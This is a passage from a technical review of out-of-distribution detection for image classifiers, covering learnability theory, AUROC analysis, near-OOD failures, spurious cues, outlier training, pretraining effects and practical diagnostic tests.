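Detection may not be learnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited flexibility when the number of possible inputs is infinite. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that detection is still not always learnable with no limit on flexibility and a weaker requirement that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. A finite sample leaves gaps between the training examples, and the sample does not show whether a gap contains OOD inputs or familiar inputs not yet seen.

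If we also assume that every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar input, a detector can safely accept everything within τ of a training example. With τ = 0.5 and training examples at 1, 1.3 and 2, it accepts a new input at 1.4 and flags one at 2.6. The flagged input might be familiar, but such false alarms become rarer as the training sample grows. This rule amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, so the theory supports that approach if the separation holds in the space where the detector measures distance.

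Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable without such a gap if the two distributions do not overlap and either all the possible ID distributions or all the possible OOD distributions have sufficiently smooth densities. They suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

Fang and colleagues also show that, for fully connected networks and distributions that do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition only formally, because there are 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

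### What reshaping does to AUROC

The learnability results concern detectors in general. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined a narrower question, which is when a change to an existing score improves it. Their main identity follows from the definition of AUROC as the share of ID-OOD pairs in the right order. If no scores tie, then

change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled

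In a corrected pair, the OOD input ranked above the ID input before the change and ranks below it afterwards. A spoiled pair is the reverse.

In the first AUROC example, two ID images scored 3 and 1 and two OOD images scored 2 and 0, which gave an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose a change raises the ID scores to 4 and 2 and the OOD scores to 4.5 and 0.5, so that every image looks more familiar than before. The ID image that scored 3 used to rank above the OOD image that scored 2, but it now ranks below it, with a score of 4 against 4.5. The other three of the four ID-OOD pairs keep their order, so the AUROC falls by 0.25, to 0.5.

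Small score changes can switch the order only of pairs with almost equal scores, so the average change over all pairs can be misleading. Wang and Xiao tested this by moving features slightly away from their class centre. In 14 of 15 runs, the relative score change in the closest 5% of pairs had the same sign as the change in AUROC. On three datasets, the average over all pairs had the opposite sign to the AUROC change.

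They also proved that no change to the order of scores can improve detection for every OOD distribution. Suppose the original score ranks input x above input y, and the new score reverses them. If every familiar input were x and every OOD input were y, the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0. A new score that never reverses or ties any pair would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The theorem applies to any reshaping of activations that changes the ranking. It is not an argument against reshaping, because swapping x and y gives a case in which the new score is perfect and the original fails completely. The distributions in the proof are also artificial, with a single input each. The theorem shows that no such method is guaranteed to help on every task, though one may still help on a particular task.

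Wang and Xiao showed the problem on real images by moving each image's features towards those of training examples from the best-matching class. With the number of steps chosen on ImageNet, this raised the AUROC on held-out ImageNet data from 0.718 to 0.729. The same rule and number of steps lowered the AUROC in all nine runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, by an average of 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points depending on the dataset. The best-matching class didn't change in any of the 20,205 trajectories they checked, so drift to another class didn't cause the drop.

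### Very simple images

Detectors can miss even inputs that look nothing like the training data. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* tested them on handwritten digits from MNIST, using classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which contains colour photographs of animals, plants and objects. The table shows the FPR95, the share of digits accepted as familiar.

| Score | WideResNet | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
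| Energy | 0.01% | 62.9% | 19.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| ViM | 97.0% | 41.5% | 96.9% |
| k-NN | 31.3% | 1.6% | 83.5% |

Mahalanobis distance accepted nearly all the digits on all three networks, although a person would easily reject every one. Its AUROC on the WideResNet was 0.434, so a digit usually scored as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 image. The energy score was almost perfect on the WideResNet but accepted most digits on the DenseNet, where k-NN worked best.

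The paper attributes these failures to feature variation being concentrated in a few directions that separate the classes. On the WideResNet, those directions contained 490 times as much variation as all the others together. A simple image may differ from the training data mainly in the other directions, where even an unusual difference is too small to affect an ordinary distance. The paper's proposed remedy, D-KNN, computes nearest-neighbour distances separately in the two sets of directions, puts them on the same scale and adds them. D-KNN cut the FPR95 for digits from 31.3% to 2.3% on the WideResNet and from 83.5% to 54.9% on the ResNet-18, but raised it from 1.6% to 5.5% on the DenseNet.

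The explanation fits k-NN better than Mahalanobis distance, which already gives more weight to differences along directions where the features vary little. The familiarity hypothesis suggests another possible cause. If a plain digit activates few of the network's features, its feature vector is short and its logits are small. The energy score then flags the digit, while unnormalised Mahalanobis distance may accept it. Comparing feature-vector lengths or repeating the test with Mahalanobis++ would check this.

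The scores rank differently on camera noise. When the D-KNN paper used CIFAR-100 images with added Gaussian noise as OOD inputs, energy had an AUROC of 0.779 and k-NN had 0.934. Other benchmarks would count these images as ID because they still show familiar classes. D-KNN reached 0.949, only 0.015 above ordinary k-NN. The abstract reports a larger improvement, from 0.797 to 0.949, because it compares D-KNN with maximum softmax probability.

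Assumptions that work for photographs can also fail in another field. *MOOD* (2026) tested post-hoc detectors on models that predict properties of materials, such as how they respond to an electric field. Across 264 settings, every detector without OOD labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Distance scores were the best family, but choosing the best one for each setting still gave an average AUROC of only 0.553. These models predict numbers instead of classes, so the result doesn't apply directly to classifiers.

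### Assumptions that fit the expected novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Detectors therefore have to make such assumptions, but they can still be useful in a particular system if the assumptions hold for the unfamiliar inputs it will meet.

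A food-sorting camera will never capture most of the images on which a detector could fail. It may photograph stones, plastic and unfamiliar plants, or produce blank frames if its sensor is faulty. If the energy score separates all of these from the food, its failure on some other distribution doesn't matter in practice.

Mondal and colleagues' theory of activation shaping supports this view, because it implies that each established rule is a reasonable choice for some kinds of unfamiliar input. Their own more flexible rule was the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on every dataset and network they tested, although they used OOD images to tune it.

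The list of expected inputs limits how well the defence works. Someone has to collect examples of these inputs and check that the score separates them from familiar images on the network being used, because the digit results show that a different network can reverse the outcome. Blank frames, noise and plain shapes belong on the list even if nobody expects them, since they are easy to generate. If two scores fail on different items, combining them may cover both, but the combination needs the same check. New classes that closely resemble known ones are harder to cover because a classifier often accepts them with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem the "familiarity trap".

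## Novel inputs that resemble familiar ones

A detector is most likely to miss a new class when the classifier has learned nothing that separates that class from a known one. In *Position*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem goes beyond particular scores, because the usual detectors measure the wrong thing. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a score based on logits or probabilities measures how unsure the classifier is about the label. Both scores can be normal for an input from a new class.

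### Dogs that land among the cats

In an extended version of the paper, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images correctly. The network had learned to distinguish cats from vehicles, but its training did not reward distinguishing cats from dogs. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' along the two main directions of variation. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

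Switching to the logits cannot fix this, because they depend only on the features. In a related test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

A network with only two or three classes can ignore almost everything about an image. An ImageNet classifier has to separate a thousand classes and learns far more features, so we can't infer from these examples how common the problem is in larger networks.

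### The oracle test

Li and colleagues collected the features of ID and OOD images from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features labeled ID or OOD, and measured its AUROC on other images from the same datasets. An ordinary detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle's AUROC is a rough upper limit on what a feature-based score could achieve.

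They also looked for the feature directions that were most useful for each OOD dataset. For this they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. The detector's error, 1 − AUROC, then splits into three parts:

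- **Indistinguishable features:** 1 − the oracle's AUROC.
- **Irrelevant features:** the AUROC that Mahalanobis distance gains when it uses only the selected directions.
- **Other error:** the gap that remains between this improved detector and the oracle.

Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, or 0.86 with the selected directions, and the oracle has an AUROC of 0.92. Of the total error of 0.25, 0.08 comes from indistinguishable features, 0.11 from irrelevant ones and 0.06 from other causes.

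Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Irrelevant features were also a large problem. Selecting directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the vision transformers.

Irrelevant directions add noise to Mahalanobis distance, which can hide a new class. Suppose familiar features vary independently along 100 directions, each with a variance of 1, and a new class differs by 3 standard deviations along just one of them. A linear classifier that uses this direction has an AUROC of about 0.98. Mahalanobis distance instead adds up the squared deviations along all 100 directions. For familiar images, this sum averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The new class raises the average by only 9, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

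The useful directions depend on the OOD data, so nobody can select them in advance. With a small vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist. ActSub showed a similar trade-off between near-OOD and far-OOD images. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount unhelpful directions using ID data alone, but on the vision transformers they barely improved on plain Mahalanobis distance and sometimes did worse.

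Li and colleagues call the error from indistinguishable features irreducible, which is too strong a claim to rest on a linear test. Suppose one known class lies at −1 on some axis, another at 1, and a new class at 0. A linear score cannot rank both known classes above the new one, and its AUROC is 0.5. The distance to the nearest class mean separates the new class from the known ones perfectly. A poor oracle result is therefore a warning about the features, but a more flexible classifier might still find a difference.

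Balachandran found a similar gap with other data and discusses Li and colleagues' argument. In 19 tests on images, text and documents, a linear classifier trained with the true answers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and ordinary detectors usually did worse. The gap was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 images against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 in most near-OOD tests. It was largest for a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the linear classifier reached 0.882 and the best ordinary detector 0.595.

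These gaps don't cleanly measure what detectors miss, because the supervised classifier used the network's responses to switched-off attention heads, while Mahalanobis distance and k-NN used the ordinary features. In one test, Mahalanobis distance even scored higher than the classifier, at 0.940 against 0.918. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as the OOD data become more similar to the training data. The original similarity measure came from a detector, and with an independent measure the correlation shrank from −0.79 to −0.035.

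### Doubt about the label

Output-based scores can also flag a familiar image as novel because its label is ambiguous. This can happen when classes are similar or when a photograph shows several classes at once. A desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor has several correct labels, so a good classifier should divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, the set of new classes chosen to avoid differences in picture style. Output-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

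Classifiers also often gave confident labels to inputs from new classes. Li and colleagues tested four output scores on 14 networks, using ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD data. Every score had an average FPR95 above 60%, including 66.5% for maximum softmax probability. Better networks reduced the error rate, but it remained high. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 83% with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model.

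Output scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, and a ResNet-50 labelled many of them with high confidence. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of these images show zebras, so some of the confident labels may have been correct, which makes the example weaker than it looks.

The language results need a similar correction. The language model BART had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. With sentence pairs based on image captions (the SNLI dataset) as OOD data, the output scores had FPR95s of 95% to 96%. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so under the usual definition this is covariate shift, and a detector aimed at new classes should accept the pairs. The QNLI dataset, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, is better evidence because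 its task is different. The FPR95s on QNLI were between 83% and 88% in the results table, although the paper's text gives figures above 92%.

### Familiar backgrounds and other misleading cues

An input can also resemble the training data in features unrelated to the class. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) measured this with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers controlled how well the background predicted the label by changing how often waterbirds appeared on water, then tested detectors on landscapes without a bird.

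When the background carried no information about the label, the average FPR95 on these empty scenes was 59.9%. It rose to 74.2% with a moderate correlation, when 70% of the birds had the matching background, and was little higher, at 74.4%, when 90% did. With the 70% training set, FPR95 was only 37.4% on OOD images that did not share the backgrounds. The classifier often gave an empty scene the label of the bird that usually appeared there.

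Misleading cues can include facial features as well as backgrounds. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a hair-colour classifier whose training photographs link hair colour to gender. Its OOD images show bald men, who have no hair to classify but have the facial features that the network associates with a colour. The paper also tests images with several misleading cues at once, such as a background and an accompanying object.

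Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to make the network respond less to backgrounds. They apply the last layer to each position in the final feature maps and treat a position as background if it gives the correct class a very low probability. They then fine-tune the network to produce shorter feature vectors at these positions. This also shortened the vectors of real OOD images, which lowers their energy scores. Two of the four OOD test sets in their ImageNet experiments consist of scenes, which are much like backgrounds, so those tests suit the method. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the detector is no longer purely post-hoc.

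Resemblance can make detection easier, as it often did for the foreign marks that Anthony and colleagues studied. A score based on feature length, for example, had an AUROC of 0.825 for ink marks similar in colour to the region the classifier relies on and 0.562 for marks of a different colour. For colour charts left in the picture, the corresponding values were nearly equal, at 0.605 and 0.599. A practitioner therefore can't predict from appearance alone which inputs a detector will miss.

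### Combining scores or networks

CORE's results show that a well-chosen combination of detectors that fail on different inputs can raise average performance. But when Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to maximum softmax probability, the sum helped some networks on Textures and gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM was similarly inconsistent. No combination can separate a dog from a cat if the network gives both the same features.

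*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) proposes adding a signal for near-OOD inputs to an existing detector. The directions that expose far-OOD inputs contain little information about how images vary within one class, so the method projects an input into a subspace fitted to its predicted class and checks whether it lies where training images of that class are common. This could reduce the error from irrelevant features, but the network must still represent the new class differently from the familiar one.

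Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring disagreement between several trained networks, which should agree where training data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement measures uncertainty about the model's weights, which disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though classes outside the training set still exist. They trained a linear layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of a single model.

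The experiment's result may not hold for ensembles of whole networks. Unlimited familiar data can determine the weights of a linear layer, but they don't determine how a deep network responds to images unlike any in the training set, so separately trained networks could still disagree about those images. But the networks may all have learned the same shortcut and agree that the dog is a cat.

### Training with outliers

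Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images, called outliers, to the training data. The usual loss trains the network to label familiar images, and a second term trains it to give every class the same probability on the outliers. Li and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on familiar classes in changed conditions by more than ten percentage points, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images.

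Another option is to add an "other" class to the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the extra class works only when its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that will appear later.

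In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested these remedies on photographs of apple leaves. The classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, labelled leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The OOD images showed cars, textures and flowers, with flowers intended as the near-OOD case. The methods that needed outliers used 1,600 general photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The table gives AUROCs and balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy over the five leaf classes.

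| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.934 |
| Energy | No | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.934 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.936 |
| Fine-tuning the energy score | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.923 |
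| Extra "other" class | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.944 |

The two post-hoc scores usually ranked a flower as more familiar than an apple leaf, and their FPR95 on flowers was nearly 100%. Cars were about as hard to detect, although they don't look like leaves. Visual similarity as people judge it is therefore a poor guide to which inputs the network treats as similar.

Much of this failure came from the choice of score. The network's features already distinguished most flowers from leaves, but the output scores did not reflect this. Distance to the five nearest training images, computed from the original network's features, had an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers without retraining. Softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.58 according to Shah's text and 0.415 according to the results table, both clearly worse.

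The extra class did far better here than in the test by Li and colleagues, probably in part because the outliers came from many classes instead of two. Another likely reason is that all the familiar images were close-ups of apple leaves, so the network could learn a fairly simple rule for what belongs. It may also have learned differences in framing or camera that have little to do with content. The result shows that general outliers can work well in a narrow field, but the study didn't test the hardest inputs, such as leaves from other crops or an unknown apple disease, which would be much closer to the training data than a flower.

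Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, make artificial outliers instead of collecting real ones. They mix the features of two images from different classes and train the network to give such mixtures shorter feature vectors than real images. If two class means have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, their midpoint has a length of about 0.7, so the training reinforces a difference that already exists.

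In near-OOD tests, BootOOD had an AUROC of 0.924 on CIFAR-10 and 0.831 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.915 and 0.816 for the best post-hoc methods in the comparison. The gains are small and depend on choosing a suitable score. Feature length was the best score on CIFAR-10 but had an AUROC of only 0.431 on CIFAR-100. The method also assumes that new classes lie between known ones, but the dogs in the three-class example overlapped with the cats.

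### Larger pretraining

The strongest evidence that near-OOD detection can improve came from pretraining on more varied images. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.96, up from a previous best of 0.85. The researchers tried the task themselves and also scored about 0.96.

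The size of the pretraining set doesn't fully explain the gain. A ResNet-50 pretrained on the same set reached only 0.817. A vision transformer pretrained without labels reached 0.888, while one pretrained with labels and stopped at a similar CIFAR-100 accuracy reached 0.931.

Such pretraining also makes it unclear which classes count as new. ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of animals and vehicles, including some that match CIFAR-10 classes, so the network has learned about these classes even though the final classifier has no labels for them. Li and colleagues noticed the same effect with ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K. Detection improved abruptly for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. This improvement is useful if the pretraining covers the new classes that will appear in practice, but it is weaker evidence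 of how well the network detects classes it has never encountered.

Fort and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the features using a few labelled outliers. One image per CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten per class raised it to 0.995. This fits the oracle results, because the features already contained the difference and the classifier needed only a few examples to learn it.

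Using larger networks did not by itself remove the problem. Li and colleagues applied the oracle test to 12 networks of different sizes. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, the error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer, much harder test. It uses mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set that show a class outside ImageNet's thousand, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". The test contains 655 images from 522 classes. Because the images went through ImageNet's normal collection process, a detector can't rely on a difference in source.

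The study tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers. The lowest FPR95 on the new images was 64.4%, from relative Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3-7B. The best detector on a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 80.2%. For EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier, the lowest FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new images. With 655 images, sampling error is less than four points either way, so chance can't explain the difference.

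The selection makes the test unusually severe, because a person had already mistakenly given every image an ImageNet label. ImageNet's training images came from the same process and probably contain similar mistakes. If so, some networks learned to label barbs as electric rays, and accepting another barb would be consistent with that training. The results describe the most easily confused new classes, not near-OOD inputs in general.

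Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models trained on images with captions, which compare a picture with class names. Their detector adds up the picture's similarity to the familiar names, F, and to a list of unfamiliar names, N:

S(x) = F / (F + N)

The results depended heavily on the list. Averaged over eight models, FPR95 was 74.6% with general dictionary words and 58.6% with names that a language model generated as close relatives of the familiar classes. With the correct names of the new classes, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%. A usable detector couldn't rely on that last list, because it requires knowing the new classes in advance. Like the oracle, it shows that a model can represent the difference well even when the detector lacks the information needed to detect it.

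These findings support a narrower version of the argument by Li and colleagues. In-distribution data alone often fail to show which differences matter, and sometimes the network has not learned those differences. Broader pretraining helps the network learn the missing features, and examples or names of likely new classes help the detector use those features. Neither helps much with an unanticipated class that looks like a known one.

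### Inputs altered to look familiar

An attacker can alter an input so that a detector scores it as familiar, even though a person sees little change. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports that maximum softmax probability, applied to a CIFAR-10 classifier under attack, had an AUROC of 0.038 and an FPR95 of 99.99%. It nearly always ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

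The paper's defence gives higher scores to inputs whose confidence stays stable under small disturbances. It raised the AUROC to 0.527 and lowered FPR95 to 89.8%, a large recovery but still close to chance. ODIN, which also changes the image before scoring it, sometimes made the original score worse under attack. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure performance on attacked inputs, so a system that may face deliberate evasion needs a separate test and safeguards beyond the detector.

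### Finding the problem in a working system

The most direct check is to retrain the classifier without a class that resembles others, exclude that class from the detector's statistics too, and see whether the detector flags it. Excluding the class only from the statistics avoids retraining, but the network will still have learned features for it, so the result may overstate how well the detector handles novel classes.

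Testing a detector on only one held-out class can make it look much better than it is on harder ones. When Balachandran held out different kinds of document, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.937 for memos, 0.914 for forms, 0.880 for résumés and 0.862 for scientific papers. In the newsgroup test, its AUROC for posts about Mac hardware was 0.514.

It also helps to look at the novel inputs that the detector accepts, grouped by predicted label. If nearly all of them receive one label, the new class probably overlaps with that known class. If they share a background or an accompanying object, a large drop in the score after blurring or replacing it suggests that the detector was responding to it.

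In a deployed system these inputs are hard to find because they are mixed in with the familiar inputs the detector accepted. In the earlier example with 1% OOD inputs, the detector accepted 60 of them along with 9,405 familiar inputs, so a random sample of 500 accepted inputs would contain about three OOD inputs. Checking the accepted inputs with the lowest scores may turn up more, but it would miss the ones that look most familiar, so some of the inputs checked should be chosen at random.

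Once a few hundred novel examples are available, the oracle test can show what needs to change. The test is to train a linear classifier on the penultimate features of half the novel inputs and half the familiar ones, measure its AUROC on the remaining inputs, and compare that with the detector's AUROC on the same images.

| Oracle | Detector | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The features barely differ | A network with broader pretraining, or retraining with the new class included |
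| High | Low | The score uses the wrong directions or ignores the features | Another score, or a small classifier trained on the novel examples |
| High | High | No problem with this kind of input | The same test on other kinds |

The novel and familiar images should come from the same camera or source, or the linear classifier may separate them by differences in compression or lighting. With 2,048 features and only a few hundred images, the classifier can also fit the training half perfectly by chance. It therefore needs regularisation, which penalises large weights, and should be judged only on the other half. A high result there applies only to the kind of novelty in the sample, because the feature directions that distinguish an unfamiliar fish may be useless for detecting an unfamiliar bird.
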